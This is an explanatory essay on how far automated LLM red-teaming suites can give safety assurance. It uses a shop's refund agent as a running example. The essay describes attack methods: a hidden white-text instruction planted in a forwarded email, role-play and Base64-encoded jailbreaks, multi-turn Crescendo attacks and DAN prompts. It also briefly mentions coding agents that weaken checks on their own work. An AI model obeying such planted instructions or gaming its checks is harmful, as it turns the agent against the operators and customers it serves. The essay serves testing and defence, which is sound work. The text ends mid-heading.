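# Can off-the-shelf automated red-teaming suites provide meaningful safety assurance?

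## What a red-teaming scan is and what it might prove

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find the weak points before a real attacker does. In artificial intelligence, it means trying to make a language model, or a product built on one, do something its maker or operator has ruled out, such as revealing private data or paying out money. People used to do most of this by hand, but much of it is now automated. A red-teaming suite is a ready-made program that sends attacks to an AI system according to a configuration file, grades the replies and writes a report. One run of the suite is a scan, and the system under test is the target.

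A company may show the report to a customer, an auditor or its own board as assurance. Assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about the system, based on evidence that others can check. Whether the report provides it depends a good deal on which claim the reader has in mind.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent, built on a language model, that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. Before putting the agent live, the shop runs a red-teaming suite against it. The suite makes 300 attempts, using 20 variants of each of 15 templates. One template is an email whose sender says that a manager has already approved the refund. Its 20 variants might be five wordings of that story, each sent in four forms (plain English, Spanish, an encoded string and role-play). The suite then reports how many attempts succeeded, and somebody at the shop has to decide what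 that count means.

### Three kinds of test under one name

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams to test the security of classified systems.

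Security professionals distinguish three activities. A red team imitates an adversary and may use any route that adversary might, including phishing the staff or walking into the building. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into an agreed system and record how they got in. A vulnerability scan takes very little expertise to run because a program checks the system against a catalogue of known weaknesses.

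The AI industry adopted the term "red teaming" and used it for all of these. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined it about as broadly, as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, uses that wording. Both definitions cover a month of work by specialists as well as an overnight run of a free program.

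The makers of these programs use "red-teaming" and "vulnerability scanning" interchangeably. On its home page for *garak*, a suite for testing large language models (LLMs), NVIDIA describes the program as both an "LLM vulnerability scanner" and a "red-teaming & assessment kit". The project page of Promptfoo, another suite, has a link labelled "Red Teaming (vulnerability scanning)". The older security term for what these programs do is "scanning".

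A scan covers much less than a full red-teaming exercise. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes eight phases of a full exercise: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the ways in, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A scan automates exploitation and reporting and covers the other six only lightly. It also leaves out conventional break-ins. A penetration tester at the shop would try the order database, the staff passwords and the payment service, while the scan only sends emails.

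### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most attacks in a suite belong to one of two families. One is the jailbreak, in which a user's input gets a model to do something its maker or operator forbids. Suppose the shop has told its agent never to compare its prices with a rival's. A customer asks the agent to play a newspaper columnist reviewing kettles from both shops, and the agent makes the comparison in that role.

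In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the system reads as part of its job, such as an email or a web page, and those instructions turn the system against its user or operator. Suppose a customer forwards a courier's delivery notice to the shop without noticing a line of white text on a white background. The line tells any assistant reading it to end its reply with the word "pineapple". That instruction is harmless, but if the agent's reply ends in "pineapple", it has obeyed a stranger, which matters because this agent can issue refunds.

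Reports do not always distinguish between the two. OWASP's *AI security testing* guide uses "prompt injection" to cover jailbreak attempts too, and calls planted instructions "indirect prompt injection". A line reading "prompt injection: passed" in the shop's report could therefore mean only that the agent resisted instructions typed directly to it. OWASP advises testers to send planted instructions through the same route and filters as untrusted data in production, which for the shop means real emails with real attachments.

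### How a suite works, from target to report

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) tried out four free suites and found much the same design in each. The suites use different terms for nearly the same sequence of steps.

The operator first gives the suite a target, which is an address to send attacks to. The target may be a bare model or a whole application with its instructions, data and tools. Promptfoo's *Architecture* page lists over 30 types of target, among them web interfaces, models reached directly, and a browser that the suite operates as a person would. If the shop enters only the address of the underlying model, no attack can produce a refund, because a bare model has no refund tool. According to Strands Agents' *Red teaming* guide, data theft and overreach also surface only when the tools are present.

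Next the suite needs attacks, which may come from a fixed list or from a second language model acting as the attacker. Attacks on a fixed list are static, meaning they are written before the test and do not change in response to the target's defences. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how an attacking model writes a prompt to suit the application, the suite sends it and captures the response, and a grader decides whether the test case passes. The attacking model can also carry on a conversation. In Promptfoo, it receives the earlier exchanges and writes follow-ups until an attack works or the suite reaches its limit of attempts. This is a modest version of an adaptive attacker, a person or program that studies the target's defences and changes its attacks until one works.

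The suite then multiplies the attacks by transforming them. It may translate a prompt, wrap it in a story, or encode it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Promptfoo's developers call these transformations strategies, PyRIT's call them converters and garak's call them buffs. Testers use them because a model that refuses a plain request sometimes grants the same request in disguise. Some disguises work better than others. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports on a test by the security firm Dreadnode against Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from Meta. Attacks in Base64 succeeded 75 percent of the time, and those that gave the model a persona to play succeeded every time.

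The grader, which many papers call a judge, decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a string rule that searches the reply for telltale words, or a model that reads the attack and the reply and gives a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Both kinds make mistakes often enough to change a report's headline figure. With an agent, it is better to check downstream for the effect itself than to rely on the reply, and OWASP recommends doing so. In the shop's case, that means checking whether a refund went out.

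The scan ends with a report. Promptfoo sorts its findings by type of weakness, severity and route of attack, and adds steps for fixing them. garak prints a row for each family of attacks. According to an older copy of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page, from late 2024, the suite sent every prompt ten times by default, and a single bad reply marked the row as a failure. Readers tend to remember the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the grader counts as successful. The two shares can differ widely. If one variant in 20 gets through for each of the shop's 15 templates, and each template counts as a goal, the rate is 5 percent of attempts and 100 percent of goals. Dreadnode's overall rate against Llama Scout was 85 percent, across 68 goals and 674 attacks, but Help Net Security does not specify whether that is a share of goals or of attacks.

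### The suites on offer in late 2026

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed 16 products on 9 November, ten of them open source. The four below are among the best known. Their release numbers come from that index, except for PyRIT's, which comes from Microsoft's *PyRIT* download page, and Giskard's, which comes from the Giskard library's page.

| Suite | Owner | Licence | Release | Typical use |
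|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 | Running a large catalogue of known attacks against a model |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 | Scripted and multi-turn attacks by a security team |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 | Testing an application while its developers build it |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | Version 3 | Testing agents, with the scanner as one package of several |

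garak is the closest to a classical scanner. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it with Nmap, a program from 1997 that discovers machines on a network by sending packets and analysing what comes back. In garak, "probes" send prompts and "detectors" analyse the answers. When Brokman and colleagues tested the suites in 2024, garak relied mainly on fixed prompts and string rules, while PyRIT used models for both attacking and grading. PyRIT has since grown a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, so the line between a scanner and a workbench for experts has blurred. Giskard's developers rebuilt their library from scratch for version 3. They also sell a platform, Giskard Hub, with continuous red teaming.

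Promptfoo offers the widest range of attacks. Its *Red Team Plugins* page lists 157 "plugins", each of which generates one type of attack, from hate speech to unauthorised contracts. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and now owns it, which raises a question of independence when the target runs on an OpenAI model. Larger firms have also been buying the commercial suites. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode.

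Users range from single developers to very large companies. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it, as have teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. OpenAI says enterprises also need clear records for oversight, governance and accountability. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for a smaller user, a team that has just launched an internal chatbot when the security department asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. The team wants an immediate answer using hardware it already has.

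Suites can give that answer cheaply because the attacks already exist and grading is automated. According to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* page, the free edition includes 10,000 probes (requests to the target) a month. The shop's 300 attempts, at one request each, would use 3 percent of that, and the shop would pay only to run its own agent. Suites also require little labour. In the Dreadnode test, one operator took about three hours to go from describing goals in plain language to having run 674 attacks, although a full assessment with the same software takes days.

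### Three claims a report may have to support

"The agent passed red teaming" can stand for at least three different claims, and they need very different evidence.

The most modest claim, the known-attack claim, is that particular known attacks do not work on this version of the agent. To support it, the shop needs the list of attacks, the agent's exact version and settings, and a correctly graded record of each attempt. It also needs to repeat each attack, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so one refusal is weak evidence that it will refuse again. Scans are better suited to this claim than to the others. A scan no longer supports the claim once the shop changes the model, the instructions or the tools, but the shop can then run the scan again. Strands Agents recommends keeping every attack that once succeeded and re-running it after each fix.

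A rate claim is a claim that attacks drawn from a described population succeed less often than a stated rate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, counts it among the benefits of automation that testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a failure is. OWASP likewise asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. The arithmetic is easy once the sample is sound, but getting a sound sample is hard. Testers have to define the population, sample from it at random, make enough independent draws, and know how often the grader errs. The shop's 300 attempts are a fair sample of what this suite produces from these 15 templates. But the shop presumably cares about the emails that dishonest customers will send, and nobody has sampled those. The attempts also aren't independent, because 20 versions of one story are likely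 to fail together or work together.

The worst-case claim is that no attacker with stated means can cause a stated harm. One successful attack in a scan refutes this claim, but no number of failed attacks can establish it, because a real attacker can use attacks that aren't in the suite. Evidence for the claim must come mostly from how the system is built. Suppose the shop's payment service, which is ordinary code, rejects any refund larger than the price of the order, whatever the agent requests. The claim that no email can extract more than the order price then rests on that code, and an engineer can check it without sending the agent any emails. OWASP recommends this kind of check, with crafted requests sent directly to the access controls, and warns that a control that exists only in the model's instructions is not enforced against injection. Attempts by skilled, adaptive attackers also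 provide some evidence, if the report states their budget and access.

### What the two sides dispute

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes how Microsoft's red team added automation to what had been fully manual probing, which let it cover more attack strategies than people could try by hand. Microsoft already had experts, but most organizations have none, and for them the realistic alternative to a scan is probably no adversarial test at all. NVIDIA says the aim of garak is to lift the "LLM security poverty line". An organization can also run the same 300 attempts on next month's version and compare the results, which people could not do as exactly or as cheaply.

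*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined the research literature and six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI developers on their own models, and found no agreement on what such an exercise should cover or disclose. Some testers with little time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce, so harder areas could go untested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". None of the six exercises was an off-the-shelf scan, so the findings apply to such scans only by analogy, though a fixed menu of attacks seems at least as likely to leave harder areas untested. They also repeat an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may end up sharing less about the weaknesses they know of.

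*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors. That reassurance sells whether or not the test was any good, and the software makes it easy to produce. Unless the user narrows the selection, a Promptfoo report covers every compliance framework the suite supports, including the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* page. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance tags is "easy to mistake for security". The worry is that producing findings takes the place of fixing them. Majumdar and colleagues similarly say that red teaming in general becomes a performance without a process for tracking, repairing and retesting the flaws it finds.

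The toolmakers agree with the sceptics about what a clean scan proves. Strands Agents tells users that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee". Microsoft said, in a statement that SecurityWeek quoted, that PyRIT is no replacement for manual red teaming. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether buyers and regulators will heed such warnings, and partly about how much evidence a pass provides. The shop could test the second question by planting a few known weaknesses in a copy of its agent, running the same 300 attempts, and counting how many of the weaknesses the scan finds.

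## Configuring the scan and measuring what it covers

Coverage is the share of a system's faults, or of the ways into it, that a scan can reach and detect. The shop's suite will report how many of its 300 attempts succeeded, but it can't report coverage because nobody knows how many faults the agent has. One way to measure coverage is to plant faults in a copy of the agent and see how many the scan detects, though the result depends heavily on how the operator has set up the scan. Many set-up mistakes reduce coverage and make the report look better, because an attack that never reaches the weak point looks the same as one the agent resisted.

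### The attacker, the target and the connection

The operator should start with a threat model, which is a short description of who might attack the system, what they can send it, what they know and what they want. At the shop, a customer might want a refund for a kettle he means to keep. Another might want to read somebody else's order. A stranger with no account might get a customer to forward an email containing hidden instructions. If the operator considers only the refund, every attack in the scan will be a message typed by a customer, and a clean report won't cover attacks that arrive any other way.

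Promptfoo lets the operator enter such situations as "contexts", each with its own user role and login session, and generates separate tests for each. In the documentation's example, the suite attacks a support chatbot once as a logged-in customer and once as an administrator. An operator who skips this step tests only one situation. If that is a visitor who hasn't logged in, the privacy tests all pass because the shop's agent has no order history to leak.

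Even when the scan targets the whole application and not just the model, the test copy can lack the data that some failures require. For example, an agent can't reveal another customer's address if the test database contains only one customer.

The connection between suite and target can also fail unnoticed. When Promptfoo can't reach an application out of the box, users write a short script that sends it each attack and returns the reply for grading. The sample script in the documentation looks for the reply in a field called "response". If that field is missing, the script returns "No response received" as though the target had written it. Suppose the shop's agent puts its answers in a field called "answer". All 300 attempts then return "No response received", the grader finds no improper refunds, and the report shows no successful attacks. The sample script handles a failed web request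 correctly, returning an error and no output. The problem arises when a request technically succeeds, such as when an overloaded service returns a message telling the customer to try again later.

The operator can easily catch this mistake by first sending a few ordinary questions through the same connection, then reading about 20 of the raw replies to the attacks.

### Describing the agent's job

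Promptfoo uses a description of the target's purpose both to write the attacks and to grade the replies. If the configuration includes the application's own prompt, the suite infers the purpose from that prompt. If the attacks go straight to a running application, the operator has to write the description. The documentation's sample description, for a healthcare assistant, lists the assistant's features, the data it may and may not reach, its users and its security measures. It also lists identifiers such as patient and prescription numbers, which help because some attacks need believable ones, such as an order number in an attempt to see another customer's order.

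Suppose the shop writes only "a friendly assistant that answers questions and issues refunds". This omits the 30-day limit on refunds, so nothing in the description would lead the attacking model to request one on day 45. The grader lacks the same information. If a false story about a manager's approval gets the agent to issue a refund, the grader will find that the refund fits the description.

In Promptfoo, any purpose written for a context replaces the general purpose for both attacks and grading, so even a careful operator can lose a good description by accident. If the shop puts its refund rules in the general purpose and then adds a context whose purpose is "user is logged in", the tests in that context won't include the rules. Leaving the context's purpose blank would keep them.

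The 2024 version of Giskard that Brokman and colleagues examined also relied on a description of the target. It usually added a list of safety requirements, sometimes written by a second model, and used the description and the list in both the attacks and the grading.

### Choosing the attacks

Promptfoo's *Getting started* page advises users who are unsure which plugins to select to "stick with 'Default'". Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends that users always add their own prompts and policies, and gives the example of an online shop whose customer demands a full refund "even though I'm outside of policy". The second recommendation seems much better for this shop, because a general plugin can test whether the agent insults people or gives political opinions, but it can't test a return window that isn't in its configuration.

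The configuration page includes a policy that the shop could use almost word for word. It forbids refunds outside the published return window unless the customer has a manager-approved exception code. An attacking model can use that rule to generate an attack that claims a manager's approval but omits the code. Promptfoo recommends limiting each policy to one rule and including the likely pressure tactics in the policy.

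A test category can be much broader than the sample of cases a scan runs. In its demonstration, NVISO aimed for "complete test coverage" of the application's access control with three Promptfoo plugins, which test whether a user can perform forbidden actions, reach forbidden records or exceed an assigned role. These categories include the main kinds of access-control fault, but at Promptfoo's default of five tests per plugin, they would generate 15 test cases before any disguises are applied. An application with a dozen tools and four user roles has 48 combinations of role and tool, and access control could fail in any of them.

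Promptfoo assigns severity by plugin, so the label reflects the type of test rather than the damage done, and the operator can change it. One sample configuration marks unauthorized contracts as "low". A shop that gave refund-policy violations the same label could truthfully show its board a report with no critical findings, even if the scan had found serious violations.

The choice of disguises also affects what the scan covers. Promptfoo generates tests only in English unless the operator adds languages, although its documentation recommends languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, because they often expose weaknesses that a model doesn't show in English. The suite also has an optional cap on message length and drops any disguised attack that exceeds it. Base64 turns every three characters of plain English into four, so under a 280-character cap, a 240-character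 prompt gets through but its 320-character encoded version is dropped. A cap copied from the shop's chat window is realistic for chat but not for emails, which have no such limit.

The quality of the attacks depends on the model that writes them. By default, Promptfoo generates them with a remote service. A company that doesn't want to send details of its application outside can use a model on its own machines instead, but Promptfoo warns that the quality of such attacks is "generally low for most models". A scan run this way may therefore report fewer problems because its attacks are weaker, even if the agent is no safer.

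### Conversations, planted emails and working tools

Many frauds take more than one message. A customer might ask about the returns policy, complain about a late delivery, accept an apology and only then mention that a manager promised a refund. Promptfoo has five built-in strategies that hold such conversations. One of them, Crescendo, makes its requests gradually more harmful and backs up when the target refuses. None of the five is among the three strategies that run by default, so the operator has to enable them and keep each conversation in a single session. If the script opens a new session for every message, the agent can't see the earlier messages, and the suite is running only single-message attacks.

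A scan has to test planted instructions separately from attacks in the user's message. Promptfoo puts its attack text into one variable of the application's prompt, and it infers which one unless the operator names it. The shop's agent also reads forwarded emails and attachments, so a scan that puts all its attack text in the customer's message never tries the white text in the courier's notice. Promptfoo has separate plugins for instructions hidden in prompt variables, in web pages and in the documents that an application searches, but it notes that its set of well-known jailbreak templates doesn't cover modern prompt injection.

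Pasting the hidden line into the right variable may still be a poor test. The shop's mail software might strip out white text before the agent sees it, in which case the scan reports a fault that no attacker could use. Or the software might turn a PDF attachment into text that the suite never sent. The only way to find out what reaches the agent is to send a real email to a test mailbox.

Disconnecting the agent's tools is the most understandable mistake, because nobody wants a scan to issue 300 real refunds. But if the refund tool is disconnected, the agent apologizes that it can't process refunds at the moment, and the scan counts each attempt as resisted. Checking downstream for actual refunds is normally the better test, but here it makes things worse, because it finds none and so seems to confirm the false result. It is safer to use a stand-in tool that accepts the same requests as the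 real one, records them and replies that the refund has gone through, but pays nothing. The stand-in needs the same permissions and limits as the real tool. If it rejects everything above a small sum and the real one doesn't, the scan will miss the expensive failures.

The operator can check most of this before the scan begins by sending the agent a valid refund claim from an honest customer. If the agent doesn't refund that claim, it won't refund the dishonest ones either, and refusing them won't show that it can resist fraud.

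The last choice is how many attempts to make for each goal. Promptfoo's five tests per plugin are five different prompts, not five attempts with the same prompt. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A single attempt would miss it 90 percent of the time and five would miss it 59 percent of the time. The shop would need 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. It probably makes sense to make that many attempts for refunds and customer data, and fewer for rude language.

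### Equifax's scan of the wrong directory

In March 2017, before one of the largest data breaches on record, the credit bureau Equifax was looking for a newly announced flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. According to the congressional report quoted in *Equifax attacks came from China*, its security staff scanned for open-source components to find systems with a vulnerable version of Struts, and found none. Russ Ayres, the interim chief security officer, later explained that the scan had run on the root directory but not on the subdirectory where Struts was listed.

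According to IT World Canada's *Congress report*, Equifax followed that scan by adding a rule on 14 March to detect attempts to exploit Struts. The next day, it ran an updated commercial scanner twice over 958 internet-facing systems and again found nothing. Attackers got in through a vulnerable copy that the scans had missed, then sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, they stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people.

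The component scan correctly found no vulnerable Struts in the directory it searched. But the vulnerable system stayed unpatched, so the company seems to have treated the empty results as evidence that there was nothing to patch. A list of which systems used Struts would have contradicted those results. Running the same scan on a test server with a vulnerable copy in a subdirectory would have shown that the scan didn't search subdirectories.

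Equifax also had an easier search than the shop does. It was looking for specific versions of one program, which a scanner can recognize exactly. A suite that attacks a language model has to provoke the fault and then recognize it in free text.

### How many planted faults web scanners found

Researchers have tested the scanners that companies use to check websites by running them on sites with planted faults. These programs follow a site's links to find its pages and forms, enter hostile text into the forms, and examine the responses. In *State of the Art*, Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) tested eight leading scanners on a site built for the purpose and on old versions of popular web applications with known faults. Many of the scanners missed "stored" attacks, in which hostile text enters a database through one page and does its damage on another. The courier's email works similarly,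 since its text arrives first and takes effect later, when the agent reads it.

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can’t Pentest*, looked more closely at why scanners miss vulnerabilities. They built a working site where users could share and buy photos, planted 16 vulnerabilities in it, and ran eight commercial and three free scanners against it. Each scanner ran at three levels of set-up. At the lowest, it had only the address of the home page. At the next, it also had a username and password or a recorded login. At the highest, a person first browsed to every vulnerable page, uploaded a picture, bought another and used a coupon while the scanner monitored the session.

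No scanner found more than six of the 16 faults, and the weakest found two. A group of students with average security skills found 15. Together, the scanners made 50 of a possible 176 detections, or 28 percent. Of those 50, 17 came only after the extra set-up, so an operator who just entered the address and pressed start would have missed about a third of them.

Eight of the faults escaped every scanner at every level of set-up, for reasons that Doupé and colleagues traced one by one.

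| Planted fault | Why no scanner reported it |
|---|---|
| Administrators' session numbers are easy to guess | The site issues them only after an administrator logs in, and the scanners had no administrator's password |
| The administrator's password is "admin" | One scanner logged in with it but didn't report it |
| Changing a number in the address opens any user's profile | Eight scanners never changed the number, and none worked out which pages should need a login |
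| A new user's first name can carry a database command | The scanner has to create an account first |
| A picture upload can overwrite other files | The scanners couldn't upload a picture |
| A comment on a picture can carry a hostile script | The site asks the user to confirm the comment before posting it |
| Anyone with the address can open a paid picture | The fault is specific to this site and hard to spot without its source code |
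| A buyer can use one coupon repeatedly until the order is free | Finding it takes some knowledge of what coupons are for |

In several of these cases the scanner never reached the fault. Doupé and colleagues concluded that navigating a site matters as much as the attacks. Small things could stop a scanner. The site's guestbook required both a name and a comment, and one program always left one of them blank, so it never posted anything. Another ran by default in a "turbo" mode that, according to its vendor, caught 95 percent of vulnerabilities. In its simplest set-up it didn't try any hostile text in the guestbook, possibly because of that mode, and across all three set-ups it found four of the 16 faults.

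The password is a different kind of miss, because the attack worked but the scanner didn't detect it. The coupon is different again, because using a coupon twice breaks no technical rule. A scanner could have reached the coupon page and recorded everything there without detecting a problem. The same is true of the shop's refunds, which is the best argument for writing the refund policy into the configuration.

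Price did not reliably predict how many faults a scanner found. A £125 scanner found six, the same number as one costing between $6,000 and $30,000. The expensive scanner also raised between 215 and 317 false alarms, depending on the set-up, while the cheaper one raised at most six.

These scanners are now 16 years old, and some of the planted faults depended on web technology that has since disappeared, so the 28 percent figure does not apply to a modern suite. The causes of the misses are still relevant, because a suite that attacks the shop's agent also has to log in, complete a multi-step process, and take into account what a refund is for.

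### What the AI suites contain

None of the studies covered here ran an equivalent trial on AI suites, with known faults planted in an application. The closest is a comparison by Brokman and colleagues, who sorted the attacks in four free suites into five categories and ran them against four models. They used versions from the second half of 2024, which are long out of date. The fourth suite, CyberSecEval, comes from Meta and mainly tests models that write code.

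| Suite, 2024 version | Jailbreak | Context and continuation | Code generation | Gradient-based | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 2,852 | 252 | 41 | none |
| PyRIT | 310 | none | none | none | 20 |
| Giskard | 90 | 100 | none | none | none |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | none | 757 | none | none |

The figures are numbers of prompts. "Context and continuation" attacks mostly exploit a model's biases about things like ethnicity, gender and religion, and gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find text that will get past its defences. Jailbreaks were the only category that all four suites covered. garak had by far the most prompts, but 72 percent of them were in the context and continuation category, so they were less varied than the total suggests. PyRIT was the only suite that held conversations, with 20 in total.

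The success rate depended heavily on the choice of suite. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 55 percent of the time, CyberSecEval's 49 percent, PyRIT's 9 percent and Giskard's 8 percent. Each suite graded its own attacks, and the graders made many mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the sevenfold gap between garak and Giskard. A company that wanted to report a low success rate could therefore have chosen PyRIT or Giskard.

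Planted documents and misused tools had no category of their own in 2024, which made sense when the targets were bare models. The catalogues have since added tests of this kind. Promptfoo's documentation from July 2026 lists plugins for false memories planted in an agent, poisoned documents and data theft through web pages, as well as 13 plugins specifically for coding agents. One of the coding-agent plugins tests whether an agent weakens the checks on its own work instead of fixing the code.

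A longer catalogue helps anyone whose system has those weaknesses, but its length doesn't measure coverage as defined here. Brokman and colleagues judged the suites by the variety of their attacks, the number of prompts, and how often the prompts worked. All three describe what the suite sends. Calculating the share of faults it finds requires knowing how many faults there are.

### Planting faults in the shop's agent

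The shop can find out on a small scale by copying Doupé and colleagues' method. Someone other than the scan's operator plants 20 faults in a copy of the agent, following the threat model. One might be an added instruction to accept a manager's approval without a code, and another an order lookup that doesn't check who is asking. A refund that goes out twice if the customer asks twice would correspond to the coupon.

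The person who planted the faults then exploits each one by hand to confirm that it works, because missing a fault that does nothing shouldn't count against the scan. Next, the operator runs the scan with exactly the settings meant for the real agent. A fault counts as found if something in the report would lead an engineer to it. The operator should also scan an unaltered copy, since an attack that also works there hasn't detected a planted fault. Spreading the faults over several copies helps keep a large fault from hiding smaller ones.

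Suppose the scan finds 9 of the 20. The detection rate is 45 percent, but 20 faults are a small sample, and a different 20 would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's formula gives a reasonable range for a proportion from a small sample. If p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the two ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

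With p = 0.45 and n = 20, this comes to 0.458 plus or minus 0.200, or about 26 to 66 percent. The shop's scan therefore probably misses at least a third of faults like these, and perhaps nearly three quarters. Planting 100 faults and finding 45 would narrow the range to between 36 and 55 percent, but would take five times the labour.

The formula's result applies only to "faults like these." The formula accounts for chance in drawing 20 faults at random from a larger population, but the tester made up faults that he could think of, and the people who write attack suites have probably thought of many of the same ones. Coverage of faults that nobody has thought of is likely to be lower, and the formula can't show by how much.

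Which faults the scan finds may also matter more than how many. A scan that finds nine of 20 faults could have found eight of the ten that an attacker reaches by typing and one of the ten that an attacker reaches by planting text in an email. A shop with that result should distrust the scan's findings on emails and might reasonably rely on the rest.

The planted faults have to stay secret, at least until the scan is over. Doupé and colleagues built their own site partly because vendors may have tuned their scanners to do well on the famous practice sites. The same could happen inside the shop if the operator kept adjusting the settings until the scan found all 20 faults. The adjustments might be real improvements, but the shop would need 20 new faults to find out. The payment card industry has the same problem, because it tests its scanning vendors on a system with planted faults.

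### Estimating the unseen faults with two scanners

Another method needs no planted faults. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch has tags. The shop can treat the findings of two scanners as the two catches.

Suppose one suite finds 30 faults in the real agent, another finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second suite found 12 of the first suite's 30, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all faults, its 24 are 40 percent of the total, so the total is 60 (30 × 24 ÷ 12). Together, the suites found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, which leaves an estimated 18 that neither found.

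Faults are harder to count than fish. If a false claim of a manager's approval works in both English and Spanish, that might be one fault or two, and the two suites may describe it differently. It is probably best to count by cause, so that all the failures a single repair would fix count as one fault. The agent also has to stay the same between the two scans.

A more serious problem is that the arithmetic assumes the second suite is no more likely to find a fault the first has found than any other fault. Usually it is more likely to, because some faults are easy for any suite to find. Suppose the agent has 100 faults, of which 60 are easy and 40 show up only in a long conversation that neither suite holds. The first suite finds 30 of the easy ones, the second finds 24, and they share 12, as before. The estimate is still 60, which is correct for the easy faults but omits the other 40. The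 suites have found 42 faults between them, so 58 remain unseen instead of the 18 implied by the estimate.

On the photo site, the estimate would have been much too low. The site had 16 faults, eight of which no scanner found. Four of the 11 scanners found six faults each, all from the other eight, so any two of those four shared at least four faults. The highest estimate the method could have given from such a pair is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9.

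AI suites are likely to share blind spots too, because they draw on the same public material. The version of garak that Brokman and colleagues tested used DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks; Do Not Answer, a public set of harmful questions; and GCG, a published gradient-based attack. Promptfoo offers all three and a plugin built on CyberSecEval data.

The estimate can also come out far too high. If one suite specializes in typed jailbreaks and the other in planted documents, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. With no overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. The shop would do better to estimate separately for each route of attack that both suites actually test, and to treat each estimate as a minimum when the suites use similar attacks.

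## Checking whether the grader is right

Suppose the shop's scan reports that 36 of its 300 attempts succeeded. That count comes from the grader, which can flag a reply in which the agent did nothing wrong or miss an attack that worked. Engineers usually catch the false alarms, because they have to read the flagged replies to fix anything. Nobody has much reason to read the other 264, so a missed attack will probably stay in the report as a pass.

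### How string rules and model graders fail

A string rule may look for a refusal or for proof that the attack succeeded, such as a password the agent should have kept secret. One garak detector searches for phrases that ChatGPT used in its refusals and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. Such rules take almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same reply. But a list of English phrases won't match a refusal in Spanish unless it is translated first, and a quarter of the shop's attempts are in Spanish.

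Brokman and colleagues found that the 2024 version of Giskard had a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. When a role-play prompt got a model to reply that it was "able and willing to make unethical content", the rule recorded a refusal. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes the opposite mistake, in which a scan reported many jailbreaks but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

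A model grader can usually interpret "unethical" correctly in context, but it can still misapply its criteria. In an example from PyRIT, the attack prompt requested two answers to a question about hiding one's tracks online, one labeled "classic" and the other "jailbreak". The target refused in the first and gave advice in the second. The grader identified the advice but treated any refusal as making the attack a failure.

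*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes other mistakes that PyRIT's developers noticed in their model graders, which sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and sometimes passed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite language. In *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk on competitions between attackers and defenders, Jain likewise reports that basic model graders often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks.

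In a multi-turn attack, the grader's mistakes also change the test itself. PyRIT ends the attack as soon as the grader reports success. If the shop's agent says only that it will look into a refund and the grader counts that as granting one, PyRIT stops and never sends a later message that might have worked.

### The free suites' graders, in 2024 and since

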